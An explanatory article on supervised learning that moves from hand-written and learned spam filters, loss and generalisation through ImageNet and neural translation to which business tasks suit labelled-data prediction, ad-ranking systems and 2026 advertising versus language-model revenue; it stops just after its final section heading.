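# Supervised learning: how models learn from labelled examples, and why businesses rely on it

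## What supervised learning is and how it replaces hand-written rules

Supervised learning is a method of building a computer program from examples of correct answers. People collect inputs, record the correct output for each one, and run an algorithm that searches for a function that reproduces those outputs. The function then predicts the outputs for new inputs. Andrew Ng's course slides, *Introduction to Deep Learning*, list several examples: predicting whether a user will click on an advertisement from the ad and the user's details, producing a transcript from an audio clip, predicting a house's price from its features, and translating an English sentence into Chinese. A task is called classification if its output is a category and regression if its output is a number. Sorting email into spam and legitimate mail is a classification task simple enough to show every part of the method.

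### A spam filter written by hand

A programmer who wants to block spam without any learning writes rules. Three natural ones are:

1. Block the message if it contains the word "click".
2. Block it if the subject line is all capitals or ends in a row of exclamation marks.
3. Block it if it opens with "Dear Friend".

Such rules do well at first. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham reports that the "click" rule caught 79.7% of the spam in his own mail, with 1.2% false positives, meaning legitimate messages that the filter takes for spam. The remaining fifth is harder to catch. A colleague who writes "click here for the minutes" triggers rule 1 and a relative who types in capitals triggers rule 2, while a spammer avoids all three rules by writing "tap", using lower case and opening with "Hello". The programmer can add exceptions, and then exceptions to those. Graham spent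 about six months writing such rules and found that the last few percent of spam became very hard to recognise, and that every tightening of the filter blocked more legitimate mail. He estimated that most users mind losing a real message about ten times as much as receiving a spam, so tightening the filter further was not worthwhile.

Some spam filters of the time gave points to each suspicious feature and marked a message as spam if its total was high. Graham objected that nobody, including the developer, knew what a score meant or how many points a given word deserved. A learned filter can still add up points, but it uses data to set how many each feature gets.

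### The same filter learned from labelled emails

The input is an email, which the program represents as a long list with one entry for each word in its vocabulary: 1 if the word appears in the email, 0 if it does not. The label is the output that a person recorded as correct for that email, here 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. The model is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, that turns an input into a prediction. This model has one parameter $w_j$ for each word (its weight) and one constant $b$. It adds up the weights of the words present and squeezes the sum into a probability of spam between 0 and 1:

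$$s = b + \sum_j w_j x_j, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $b$ is −2 and the weights are +1.5 for "click", +2.5 for "prize", +2 for "unsubscribe", −1.5 for "minutes" and −1 for "meeting". An email with "click", "prize" and "unsubscribe" scores 4, which gives a probability of 0.98. The colleague's email, with "click", "minutes" and "meeting", scores −3, which gives 0.05. The word "click", which got the colleague's email flagged under rule 1, still raises its score, but "minutes" and "meeting" outweigh it without anyone having to write an exception.

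The model learns its weights from the labels using a loss, a number that measures how far a prediction is from the label. A common choice for this kind of model is the logistic loss, which is $-\log p$ when the label is spam and $-\log(1-p)$ when it is not. If the first email above is labelled spam, its loss is 0.02. The colleague's email has a loss of 0.05 if it is labelled legitimate but 3.05 if it is labelled spam, because the loss is large when the model is confident and wrong. A model with every parameter at zero gives each email a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. Training starts from a poor setting like this and lowers the average loss through many small corrections to the weights.

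Graham found word values more directly, by counting how often each word occurred in about 4,000 spam and 4,000 legitimate messages. His filter then used a rule of probability to combine the values of the fifteen most telling words in each new email. It missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and had no false positives. It also found signs of spam that Graham had not thought of in six months of reading it. For example, "ff0000", the code for bright red text on web pages, was as good an indicator as any pornographic word. These results come from one person's own mail, and learning does not guarantee similar ones elsewhere. Graham's later essay *Better Bayesian Filtering* describes a learned filter from 1998, by Pantel and Lin, that caught 92% of spam with 1.16% false positives. That is better than filtering on the single word "click", but not by enough to persuade people to abandon their rules,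 and the two figures come from different collections of mail.

### The learning problem, and the assumption under it

The labelled emails that the algorithm works from are the training set, $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$. Write $F$ for the family of functions that the designer allows, which for the filter means every possible setting of the word weights. Training looks for the member of the family with the lowest average loss on the training set:

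$$\min_{f \in F} \; R_S(f), \qquad R_S(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{loss}\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

What the owner of the filter wants is something else, a low average loss on emails that have not arrived yet. Call that $R(f)$, the expected loss over everything the source of emails might produce. As von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, point out, nobody can compute $R(f)$, because nobody has the source itself, only a sample from it. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) relates the two quantities by an identity that is trivial as algebra and still useful:

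$$R(f) = R_S(f) + \big(R(f) - R_S(f)\big)$$

Training reduces the first term. The second term, the generalisation gap, is how much higher the model's loss is on new inputs than on the training set. Generalisation is the model's performance on inputs outside its training. A useful model needs both terms to be small. A program that stored every training email with its label and guessed at random on anything else would have zero training loss but be useless on new email. A filter that passes every email has almost no gap, because it does equally badly on old and new email, but it is just as useless. To estimate $R(f)$, people keep some labelled emails, called the test set, out of training and measure the finished model on them.

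The perceptron, a learning algorithm from the 1950s, gives a clear example of why a low loss on old emails can mean few errors on new ones. It goes through the labelled emails repeatedly and changes its weights only when it gets one wrong or nearly wrong. If some setting of the weights separates all the spam from all the legitimate mail with some margin, a theorem limits the total number of corrections, however many emails there are. Suppose the limit is 50, and we set aside one of 10,000 emails at random and train on the other 9,999 until no mistakes remain. If the email we set aside would never have triggered a correction, leaving it out changes nothing, and the final weights classify it correctly. At most 50 of the 10,000 emails can trigger corrections, so the chance of an error on the one set aside is at most 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. The argument goes back at least to a 1974 book by Vapnik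 and Chervonenkis.

The argument depends on letting tomorrow's email stand in for the email set aside, which is valid only if tomorrow's email is drawn independently from the same source as the other 9,999. Otherwise, the 0.5% applies only to old mail. A test set has the same limit, because it measures the model only on the source that the test emails came from.

The condition holds better in some fields than in others. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf consider it a safe assumption for handwritten digits collected from many people, but badly wrong for drug discovery, where laboratory tests are so expensive that chemists choose which compounds to label, and the labelled compounds don't represent the rest. It fails for spam partly because inboxes differ. In Graham's mail, "Lisp", a programming language, was almost proof that a message was not spam, and one spam got through because it happened to mention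 Perl, Python and a friend's name. Spammers also change their wording to get past filters, so next year's mail does not come from the same source as this year's. Such a mismatch between the training cases and the cases in use is called distribution shift.

Some error can remain even with one fixed source and unlimited data. Two readers may receive the same newsletter, and one reports it as spam while the other reads it every week. If 60% of readers would call it spam, the best possible prediction is wrong 40% of the time. The people who label training emails also sometimes press the wrong button, which causes similar errors.

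### Tasks that people can do but cannot describe

Writing a rule by hand requires stating exactly what separates one case from another, which people often cannot do even when they can label each case correctly. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the example of children, who learn what a car is from seeing cars and other things, without anyone telling them the rules that make an object a car. Most adults could not state those rules. Rules for recognising a face are even harder to write, because the program receives the brightness of each dot in a picture, and all of those numbers change with the light, the distance and the turn of the head. People transcribe speech easily but cannot say which features of the sound wave distinguish a "b" from a "p" across every voice and accent. Yet they can label ten thousand photographs or type out a thousand hours of speech, and a program can learn from those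 labels without anyone having to describe the skill. Learning is unnecessary where the rule is known exactly, as in adding sales tax to a bill.

Image recognition's move to learning was easy to follow because the field had a public contest. ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million images labelled by hand by crowd workers, and from 2010 a yearly competition used about 1.2 million of them in 1,000 categories. Every team had the same training images and test set. The score was the top-5 error, the share of test images for which the right category was missing from a system's five best guesses. According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), the best result in the first two years was 25.8%, and nobody had entered a deep learning system. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers, which learn their own intermediate features from the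 raw input. In 2012 one team entered a deep network, AlexNet, which won with an error of 16.4%, about ten percentage points ahead of the runner-up. By 2014 nearly all entries were deep networks. The winning error fell to 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), compared with roughly 5% for a trained person on the same task.

The systems that AlexNet beat combined hand-written rules with learning. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' paper, describes a 2012 entry that came second in the contest's task of locating an object in the picture. That entry used hand-designed formulas to describe the image's edges and colours, summarised the results with a fixed statistical method, and learned only the last step, a linear classifier of the same kind as the word-weight spam filter. AlexNet learned every step from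 the raw colour values to the label, with 60 million parameters, so nobody had to write a description of what to look for.

Translation at Google took a similar course. The phrase-based system behind Google Translate cut a sentence into words and phrases and translated them largely independently. That statistical system had also learned from data, but engineers had designed its structure, which Schuster (2017), in the talk *Moving to Neural Machine Translation at Google*, described as "lots of individual pieces", each tuned somewhat separately. Google replaced it with one neural network that learned the whole path from source sentence to translation. A week of training covered about 300 million sentence pairs, with the translation in each pair serving as the label. In September 2016, *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* (Le and Schuster, 2016) announced that the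 network now handled all Chinese-to-English translation in the company's apps, about 18 million translations a day. By August 2017 Google had moved 97 languages or language pairs to the neural system.

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) reports that the new network made 60% fewer errors on average than the old system, in side-by-side ratings by people. Google was testing its own product on isolated simple sentences, so the figure measures progress over the old system, not quality on real documents. The new network still dropped words and mangled rare names. Schuster also listed a failure that no rule-writer would have produced, in which many translations of news sentences began with "Reuters". Presumably the training translations often began that way too, and a learned function picks up whatever regularities its labels contain, including unintended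 ones.

### Software 2.0, and what people still decide

Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist who led AI work at the carmaker Tesla, named this development "Software 2.0" in a 2017 essay of that title. In Software 1.0, a person writes the instructions. In Software 2.0, data determines the weights of a neural network, and the weights determine how the program behaves. The result is a recipe for multiplying and adding a large set of numbers, as *Wasted large language models* (2026) puts it, rather than code that a person can read. In a November 2025 passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Karpathy again explained that people specify an objective, such as accuracy at classification, and search the space of possible programs for a network that scores well on it.

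In *Deep Learning is Eating Software* (2017), Pete Warden, who worked at Google, reported that teams were replacing whole stacks of hand-written logic with single models, and that developers were becoming teachers and curators of training data. He also predicted that within ten years most software jobs would not involve programming. Nine years later, the outcome is more mixed. *The Biomimetic Architecture of Software 4.0* (2026) describes a hybrid in which learned models write ordinary source code rather than make it unnecessary. Two objections that readers raised under Warden's post still apply. One reader had no examples to train on and would not begin to collect any until the product was live. Another questioned Warden's remark that little control is lost because no one person understands a large system anyway, and asked whether this was a surrender. Some control is lost, but how much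 depends on the model. In a spam filter that gives each word a weight, anyone can look up the weight of "prize" and see why a message went to the spam folder, but nobody can explain a decision that way in a model with 60 million parameters that act on raw colour values.

People still make several choices when the function itself is learned. They choose the target, which is the quantity the labels are meant to record. What counts as spam is less obvious than it looks, and Graham wanted each user to decide with a "delete as spam" button. People also choose the data, including whose mail to use, from which months, and how many messages of each kind. Finally, they choose the loss. They care about the number of mistakes, but minimising that directly is computationally intractable even for simple weighted sums, so practitioners usually minimise a smoother stand-in, such as the logistic loss, and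 test whether the mistakes fall as well. Graham also deliberately biased his filter against false positives by counting every word in legitimate mail twice.

The filter also needs a threshold, the probability of spam above which it blocks a message. If losing a real message is ten times as bad as letting a spam through, blocking is worthwhile only when $p$ exceeds $10(1-p)$, which means $p$ must be above 10/11, or about 0.91. Graham set the threshold at 0.9 and added that its exact value mattered little because few emails landed in the middle of the range. Models are nearly always combined with some hand-written rules. Many spam filters let through any sender on a list of known contacts. Google's translation system was trained end to end, but it still chose among candidate translations using a hand-designed bonus for those that covered every word of the source sentence.

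### Learning without labels, and next-word prediction

Supervised learning is called supervised because the learner can check its answers on the training examples against the correct ones. In unsupervised learning, the data contain only inputs, so the algorithm looks for structure without correct answers to compare against. For example, an online retailer may want to group customers with similar shopping habits without deciding in advance what the groups are.

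Reinforcement learning gives the system a score for each attempt instead of the correct answer, and the system adjusts itself to earn higher scores. According to Karpathy's 2025 note, the system must be able to start again, make many attempts efficiently, and have each one rated automatically. The scores may not match what people want. Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise their translation system's BLEU score, an automatic measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. The score rose, but human judges saw no improvement.

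Self-supervised learning is harder to classify because its labels come from the data themselves. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is trained mostly by predicting the next piece of text. From "the cat sat on the mat" an algorithm can make five training pairs with no human help: the input "the" with the label "cat", the input "the cat" with the label "sat", and so on. The loss on each pair is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. If the model gave "mat" a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61, and if it gave 0.8, the loss is 0.22. With only two possible outputs, this is the same loss the spam filter uses.

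Google's translator makes the kinship plain. Its network produces a translation one symbol at a time, and the probability it assigns to a whole translation $Y$ of a source sentence $X$ is a product of next-symbol probabilities:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1};\, X)$$

That is supervised learning, since a translator wrote $Y$ as the correct output for $X$. Without $X$, the formula is a language model. Schuster's slides also note that the half of the network that writes the translation is by itself a language model.

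Whether next-word prediction counts as supervised therefore depends on the definition. It counts if the learner only needs to be able to check its answers, but not if someone must have recorded labels in addition to the inputs, and people in the field have often called it unsupervised. Eric Lehman of Google, in a message that Willison also reproduced, described the training of the company's language model BERT as "unsupervised learning from raw text" and concluded that it could largely replace huge amounts of user feedback. The narrower definition does reflect a practical difference between labels taken from text and labels recorded separately. Labels taken from text cost almost nothing and are always accurate as a record of what somebody wrote, but what they wrote may be false. If a page repeats a common mistake, the model with the lowest loss on that page is the one that predicts the mistake.

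## Which business tasks suit supervised learning

Spam filtering has advantages that many business tasks lack. Users label messages as they read them, new messages arrive all day, and a single mistake does little harm. In 2016 and 2017, several computer scientists and economists tried to identify the general features that make a task suitable for supervised learning.

### Tests for a suitable task

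Ng (2016), in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now*, told company executives that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, software can probably do it now or will soon. His examples included spotting suspicious behaviour on security video, judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, and finding abusive posts. He warned that such software needs a great deal of labelled data, up to hundreds of thousands of pictures for a photo tagger and tens of thousands of hours of transcribed audio for a speech recogniser.

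The rule fits tasks in which software copies people, since a person has to be able to supply the label. It does not cover predicting whether a particular user will click on a particular advertisement. Nobody can do that reliably in a second or an hour, but a website can get the label by showing the ad and recording whether the user clicks.

Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017), in *What can machine learning do?*, an article for the journal *Science*, cover both kinds of task. They list eight signs that a task suits machine learning, and supervised learning in particular:

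1. The task turns well-defined inputs into well-defined outputs, such as a loan application into a probability of default.
2. Large digital collections of input-output pairs exist, or someone can create them.
3. The goal is clear, and someone can measure whether the system meets it.
4. The task needs no long chain of reasoning that draws on background knowledge or common sense.
5. Nobody needs a detailed explanation of each decision.
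6. Users can tolerate some errors.
7. The relationship between input and output does not change quickly.
8. The task needs no special dexterity or mobility.

Most jobs include some tasks that meet these criteria and some that don't. A lawyer can use a model to sort documents that might matter to a case, but would have much more trouble using one to interview witnesses. A task can also change over time, as long as new examples arrive quickly enough. Spam changes constantly, but filters keep up because new email arrives faster than spammers change their methods. Even when a task meets every criterion, the model learns only statistical correlations, which may not show what causes what.

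*The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2016) argues that machine learning makes prediction cheap, much as computer chips made arithmetic cheap. Cheap arithmetic led to more accounting, and then to uses that nobody had thought of as arithmetic, such as photography. The three economists expected cheap prediction to spread in the same way, and gave driving as an example. Developers recorded millions of miles of human driving and trained systems to predict what a human driver would do, instead of writing rules for city streets.

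A prediction earns nothing until somebody acts on it. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, therefore separate prediction from judgement, which means working out how good or bad each possible result would be. Decision theory combines the two in one line. Given an input $x$, choose the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)\, u(a, y)$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the model's predicted probability of outcome $y$, and $u(a,y)$ is the value people assign to action $a$ if the outcome turns out to be $y$. In the spam filter, $u$ reflects the view that losing a real message is ten times as bad as letting a spam through. If people can settle $u$ in advance for every outcome, a company can automate the whole decision. Otherwise a person has to look at each case. For example, Agrawal and colleagues describe a device that predicts during brain surgery whether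 tissue is cancerous, but the surgeon still decides whether to remove it.

Readers of the 2016 article raised a good objection. Cheaper prediction makes human judgement more valuable if the model predicts a fact about the world, but a model that predicts what a person would decide replaces their judgement too. Driving is an example, because the label is the driver's own action, and Agrawal and colleagues accepted in 2019 that prediction could replace the driver entirely. A system that copies decisions also copies their faults, so where labels that record a result exist, Brynjolfsson and Mitchell prefer them to labels that record what somebody chose.

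### Which tests newer models have loosened

In 2017 a network usually learned a task from a large set of labels collected for that task. Large language models have already learned a great deal from text, so a large labelled data set is now much less necessary for tasks that involve reading. *What LLMs can and cannot do*, a video lesson from Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, proposes a newer rule of thumb, which is to ask whether a fresh college graduate could do the task from the instructions in the prompt alone, with no training specific to the company. Such a graduate could tell whether an email is a complaint, and so can a language model, without any training labels from the company. The company still needs some labelled emails to find out how often the model is wrong.

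A language model can also prepare the inputs for supervised learning. In *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning* (2026), a language model writes a rubric for the task, and the researchers use it to turn each case into a list of numbers, or features. They then use the labels to train a simple classifier of the same family as the word-weight spam filter. Because the rubric has already supplied the features, training only has to set their weights, which takes fewer labelled examples than learning the features as well.

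The limit on tasks that need long chains of reasoning has weakened the most. Language models now write working programs, which takes many dependent steps and a good deal of background knowledge. Progress on explanation is less clear. A language model can give fluent reasons for an answer, but the same network generates those reasons, and they may not describe the calculation that produced the answer.

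To suit supervised learning, a task still needs a clear goal, some tolerance for error and a fairly stable relationship between inputs and outputs. Training on labels also still makes sense when the data are tables of records. The DeepLearning.AI lesson, from about 2023, recommends supervised learning over a language model for predicting house prices or website visitors' purchases. The advertising models of 2026 borrow much of their design from language models, but companies still train them on their own records of clicks and purchases.

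### Why advertising fits so well

Advertising passes nearly every test, and lending, payments and online shopping share its advantages to a lesser degree. Companies in these fields already have labels, because they would record whether a user clicks, a borrower repays or a cardholder disputes a charge even if they had no interest in machine learning.

Turning such records into labels still takes some care. *On the Practice of Scaling Search Conversion Rate Prediction* (Pak, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the online retailer Coupang does it. The company links each product in a customer's search results to what the customer does within a set period afterwards, so a purchase made the next day still counts towards the search that led to it. Customers buy few of the products they are shown, so the model also learns to predict clicks and additions to the basket.

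A missing click is weaker evidence than a click, because the user may never have seen the ad. In *X-split Argus*, Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) describe a click model for a system that bids for advertising space. They set the training target for unclicked ads to a small positive number instead of zero, which lowered the model's error by about 0.18%.

The records are also hard for competitors to get. Ng estimated that many leading AI teams could reproduce another company's software within one or two years, but would find it extremely difficult to get that company's data.

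Advertising suits supervised learning because it involves many similar decisions. The system described by Ploshkin and colleagues handles about 100,000 requests a second, or more than 8 billion a day, in its largest advertising placement. A year of engineering work on the model therefore applies to some three trillion requests. A decision made 200 times a year would not justify that work or supply enough training examples.

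The company can also measure whether a new model is better. In a live experiment, or A/B test, it assigns users at random to the old model or the new one and compares the results. If each group sees $n$ ads and the click rate is $p$, the uncertainty in the measured improvement, as a fraction of the click rate, is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(1-p)}{n\,p}}$$

With a click rate of 1% and a million ads in each group, the uncertainty in the measured improvement is 1.4%, so an improvement of 0.4% would be too small to detect. With 100 billion ads in each group, the uncertainty is 0.0045%. The true uncertainty is larger because one person sees many ads, but a large platform has enough ads to detect a 0.4% improvement anyway. *Dynamic Click Destinations* (2026) reports an experiment on that scale, in which a major ad platform tested models that choose whether a click should open the advertiser's website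 or its app. Each group had more than 100 billion eligible ad showings over three weeks. The first version raised the platform's measure of advertiser value by 0.06% and the second by 0.42%.

### One auction in numbers

Suppose a website has space for one ad, and two advertisers who pay only when somebody clicks. Advertiser A bids $2.00 a click and advertiser B bids $0.50. The model predicts a click rate of 1% for A's ad and 5% for B's. The expected income from a thousand showings is

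$$1000 \times \text{click rate} \times \text{bid}$$

which is $20 for A and $25 for B. The website shows B, although its bid is only a quarter of A's.

If the model wrongly predicts 3% for B, the ad appears to be worth $15 per thousand showings, so the website shows A and earns $20 instead of $25. Users and advertisers are affected too, since a thousand showings of A bring 10 clicks and B would have brought 50.

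Many prediction errors cost nothing. B wins whenever its predicted click rate is above 4%, so a prediction of 4.5% or 9% leads to the same choice as the correct prediction. Choosing the wrong ad costs little if the two are worth nearly the same. If B's true rate is 4.1%, for example, showing A loses 50 cents per thousand impressions. Errors are more likely to affect the choice when hundreds of ads compete, because the ad with the highest predicted value is often one whose click rate the model has overestimated.

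A loss of $5 per thousand showings is half a cent per showing. If a website made this mistake on 1% of a billion daily showings, it would lose $50,000 a day, or about $18 million a year. Although each error matters little, removing a small share of them can pay for a team of engineers.

Nobody has to review these decisions one at a time because the advertisers have already expressed their judgement as a bid, which serves as $u$ in the decision rule. The website multiplies the bid by the predicted probability, so the probability itself has to be accurate, not just the order of the ads. Statisticians call this property calibration. After showing A, the website learns whether the user clicked on A but learns nothing about B, so if showing A was a mistake, the data used to train the next model won't directly show it.

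### An advertising system in 2026

*RankUp* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that the Chinese company Tencent uses to choose ads in its messaging app, Weixin. The model predicts conversions, meaning purchases or other actions that an advertiser wants from users who click. Each prediction uses more than 1,000 input fields, including categories, the sequence of the user's past actions, and numerical summaries of the user and the ad that other models have already learned.

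The labels come from 18 months of logged interactions, and the app's video feed alone supplies about 20 million examples a day. Advertisers want different results, so the model learns 32 prediction tasks together. Predicting whether someone will place an order accounts for the most advertising spending. The model has about 100 million parameters for each of the three parts of the app where it runs, ten times as many as earlier systems there. It scores ads in batches of 300.

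All of this happens while a user waits for a page to load, so time limits the design as much as accuracy does. The bidding system of Ploshkin and colleagues has a limit in the hundreds of milliseconds. A user's history can run to 8,192 events, and reading all of it for each request would take too much computing. The engineers split the work into steps:

- Once a day, one network reads the long history of every user with new activity and stores a short summary of it.
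- When a request arrives, another network reads only the user's recent events.
- The last part of the model compares each candidate ad with the stored summary and the recent events, and gives a click probability for each ad.

The system reads the history once and reuses the result for every candidate ad, because this step does not depend on the ad. The short summary loses some information, and the engineers recover part of it with a method called distillation. They train a larger model that reads the whole history but needs too much computation to run on live requests, then train the fast model to match both the larger model's scores and the recorded clicks. The fast model kept 71.6% of the larger model's advantage over the previous system.

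Meta reported in March 2026 that its newest ad model on Instagram has on the order of a trillion parameters and responds in roughly 100 milliseconds. Much of that size comes from lookup tables with a row of numbers for each identifier, so the figure may not be comparable with Tencent's. *Template-Driven Machine Learning Standardization for Large Model Fleets* (Liu, Landy and colleagues, 2026) describes hundreds of Meta models in production, which differ in the event they predict, where the ad appears, the hardware they run on and the time allowed.

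### What small reductions in error are worth

Meta and the bidding company measure error by normalised entropy, which is the model's average loss divided by the loss of a model that predicts the overall click rate for every ad. A value of 1 means that the model has learned nothing useful about individual users and ads. The new model of Ploshkin and colleagues scored 0.7146, a 0.81% improvement on the old model's 0.7204, but it still removes less than 30% of the uncertainty about who will click. Tencent uses AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random case that led to a conversion above a random case that did not.

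Meta's figures are useful because they cover many launches. *Data-Efficient Scaling-Law Discovery for Recommendation Systems via Coupled Hyperparameter Scaling* (Landy, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) reports on 34 model iterations, each of which replaced a model already in use with a larger version.

| System | Improvement in prediction | Result in live tests |
|---|---|---|
| Bidding system, Ploshkin and colleagues | Normalised entropy down 0.81% | Value of advertisers' conversions up 4.65% for the same budget; clicks up 2.96% |
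| Tencent, Chen and colleagues | AUC up 0.27% to 0.37% | Value of goods sold up 2.1% to 4.8% |
| Meta, 34 model iterations, Landy and colleagues | Normalised entropy down 0.66% on average | Main business measure up 0.36% in total |
| Meta, five half-year rounds, Liu and colleagues | Normalised entropy down 0.77% on average | Main business measures up 1.52% in total |

The 0.36% revenue gain combines 0.07% from 11 models in the first round of development and 0.29% from 23 models in the second. Landy and colleagues estimate the effect at hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which is plausible for a company that sells well over $100 billion of advertising annually. That estimate is of revenue, not profit, and the new models had 1.2 to 10 times the computing budget of the ones they replaced. The 1.52% required no extra computing when the models ran, but it counts only models that Meta launched.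 Including the 4.4% of models that failed to work with the new method lowers the average error reduction from 0.77% to 0.74%.

Tencent tested its model on 20% of traffic for 14 days and estimated the gain at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The bidding company ran its test for seven days with 6% of traffic in each group, then confirmed the gains with a reverse test a month after launch.

Similar reductions in error led to very different live results in the bidding system and in Meta's 34 iterations, probably in part because the companies measured different things. One figure covers a single advertising placement, and the other covers a business-wide total to which each model contributes a small share. A company therefore cannot tell from a better model's error rate how much value it will add, and has to run a live test. The companies also measured sales and clicks, not whether the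 buyers were better off.

In *SepLRM*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), a team mostly from ByteDance, point out that as larger models use more computing, the gains shrink while costs rise almost in proportion or faster. They propose having one large model process each user's history and share the result with many smaller models. In live e-commerce tests, this raised the value of sales by 0.35% to 4.81%.

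### Where other industries get their labels

Advertising gets its labels almost free, which is less true of other tasks that suit supervised learning.

| Task | Usual source of the label | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | A cardholder disputes a charge | The dispute may come weeks later, and a blocked payment leaves no such label |
| Speech transcription | People type what they hear | Every extra hour of audio costs more labour |
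| Medical imaging | A specialist reads the scan, or a biopsy settles the question | Specialists disagree, and mostly suspicious cases get a biopsy |
| Factory inspection | An inspector marks the defects in photographs | A good factory produces few defects to learn from |

The choice of label also limits how accurate a model can become. A model trained on doctors' readings of skin photographs learns their mistakes too, but Brynjolfsson and Mitchell note that training on the results of later biopsies can make a model diagnose skin cancer more accurately than doctors do. The limit hardly matters in speech transcription, because a careful listener's transcript is almost entirely correct.

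### Tasks that fail the tests

Some tasks suit supervised learning poorly because the right answer is hard to record. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell name psychiatric diagnosis, hiring decisions and legal cases as examples. Recruiting can still be framed as a prediction task, as Agrawal and colleagues do, by using applications and interviews to predict who will perform best. But an employer sees the performance only of the people it hired, and often records it as a manager's rating. A model trained on those records learns whom managers rated highly among the people the company already tended to choose.

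Other tasks require predicting what would happen if the company acted differently. Agrawal and colleagues count choosing an incentive to keep a valued employee as a prediction task. Past records can be misleading here. If managers mostly gave bonuses to people already thinking of leaving, the records may show that people with bonuses left more often, and a model trained on them would predict that a bonus drives people away. Giving out bonuses at random would produce better labels, but few employers would agree to it.

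Lending is a borderline case. Repayment is a clear label, but it can take years to arrive, so a model trained on loans made in good times may be used in a recession before newer repayment data is available. In the United States, a lender must also be able to give a rejected applicant the main reasons, which are hard to extract from a large network. Clicks, by contrast, arrive so quickly that Ploshkin and colleagues can update their model every day. When they left its weights unchanged in a test, its advantage over the previous system shrank by about 0.05 percentage points a day.

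A task can also pass Ng's one-second test but be a poor fit for supervised learning because errors are too dangerous. A person can judge almost instantly whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, and cameras supply plenty of examples, but a mistake can kill someone. Developers of driverless cars also have to get rare situations right, and they have the fewest examples of those.

Supervised learning is poorly suited to deciding whether to buy a competitor or enter a new country. A company faces such a choice only a few times, each case differs from the last, and the result takes years to appear. Nobody can try both options and compare them. A language model can help gather the facts and set out the arguments, but the company has too few similar past cases to teach a model which choice is right.

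## How much of commercial deep learning is supervised prediction in 2026

A common claim is that supervised learning, rather than generative AI, drives most commercial use of deep learning. Generative AI means models that produce text, images, sound or code, including the large language models behind chatbots. The main support for the claim is advertising, the largest business that runs on predictions learned from recorded outcomes. Whether the claim holds in 2026 depends on whether one measures revenue, computing load, the number of firms or the number of deployed models. Even by revenue, the answer depends on how much of an advertising company's income one credits to its models.

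### Ng's forecast of October 2023

In his Stanford talk *The Near Future of AI*, Ng (2023) drew each AI technology as a circle sized by his estimate of its value. He put supervised learning at more than $100 billion a year for a single company like Google, and thought that might double in three years. Generative AI earned much less, but he expected its revenue to much more than double in the same period and perhaps to start approaching that of supervised learning after six years. In an undated interview with VentureBeat, he also expected supervised learning to create more value than generative AI for the next couple of years.

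Ng's three-year period ended in October 2026. He did not explain how he reached $100 billion. Google's search and YouTube advertising brought in about $52 billion in the third quarter of 2023, or a little over $200 billion a year at that rate, so he in effect credited supervised learning with roughly half of that revenue.

### Advertising revenue against language model revenue

Advertising brought in $63.06 billion of Meta's $64.60 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to MediaPost's *Meta Q3* (2026). The Google figures below come from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) and, for YouTube, from Cobb's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026).

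| Business | Revenue, July to September 2026 | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, advertising | $63.06 billion | +26% |
| Google, search and other | $63.35 billion | +12% |
| YouTube, advertising | $11.2 billion | +9% |
| Google Cloud | $30.71 billion | +103% |

The three advertising lines add up to $137.6 billion for the quarter, or about $550 billion a year.

Over the three years, Meta's quarterly advertising revenue rose by about 87%, from $33.6 billion, and Google's search and YouTube advertising revenue rose by about 43%. By this measure Google, the company Ng named, fell well short of doubling. Doubling in three years requires average growth of 26% a year. Meta's advertising grew at that pace in the latest year, and Google's grew less than half as fast.

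The generative side is harder to measure. OpenAI is a private company, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, relies on a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, about the same as two months earlier and some 20% below the company's own expectations. An annualised figure, or run rate, extends a short period's revenue to a full year, and OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its own.

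Anthropic's revenue run rate was about $81 billion on 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The company calculates this by annualising usage charges from the latest 28 days and subscription charges from one month. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, slightly more than in the first half of the year. Because it is growing so fast, its run rate is well above its revenue over any past year.

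Together the two companies have a run rate of about $131 billion, 24% of the annualised advertising revenue of Google and Meta. When Ng spoke, press reports put OpenAI's run rate at a little over $1 billion. He correctly predicted that generative AI would grow faster and still be smaller in 2026, but he greatly underestimated its growth.

Part of Google Cloud's revenue counts as generative AI, since Alphabet credits much of the division's growth to demand for AI infrastructure and services. Its quarterly revenue rose by about $15.6 billion over the year, twice the combined increase from search and YouTube advertising. Alphabet's total for the division combines AI with ordinary storage and computing. Adding all of it to the model companies' revenue would also count some money twice, because those companies pay cloud providers for computing.

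### How much of the advertising revenue the models earn

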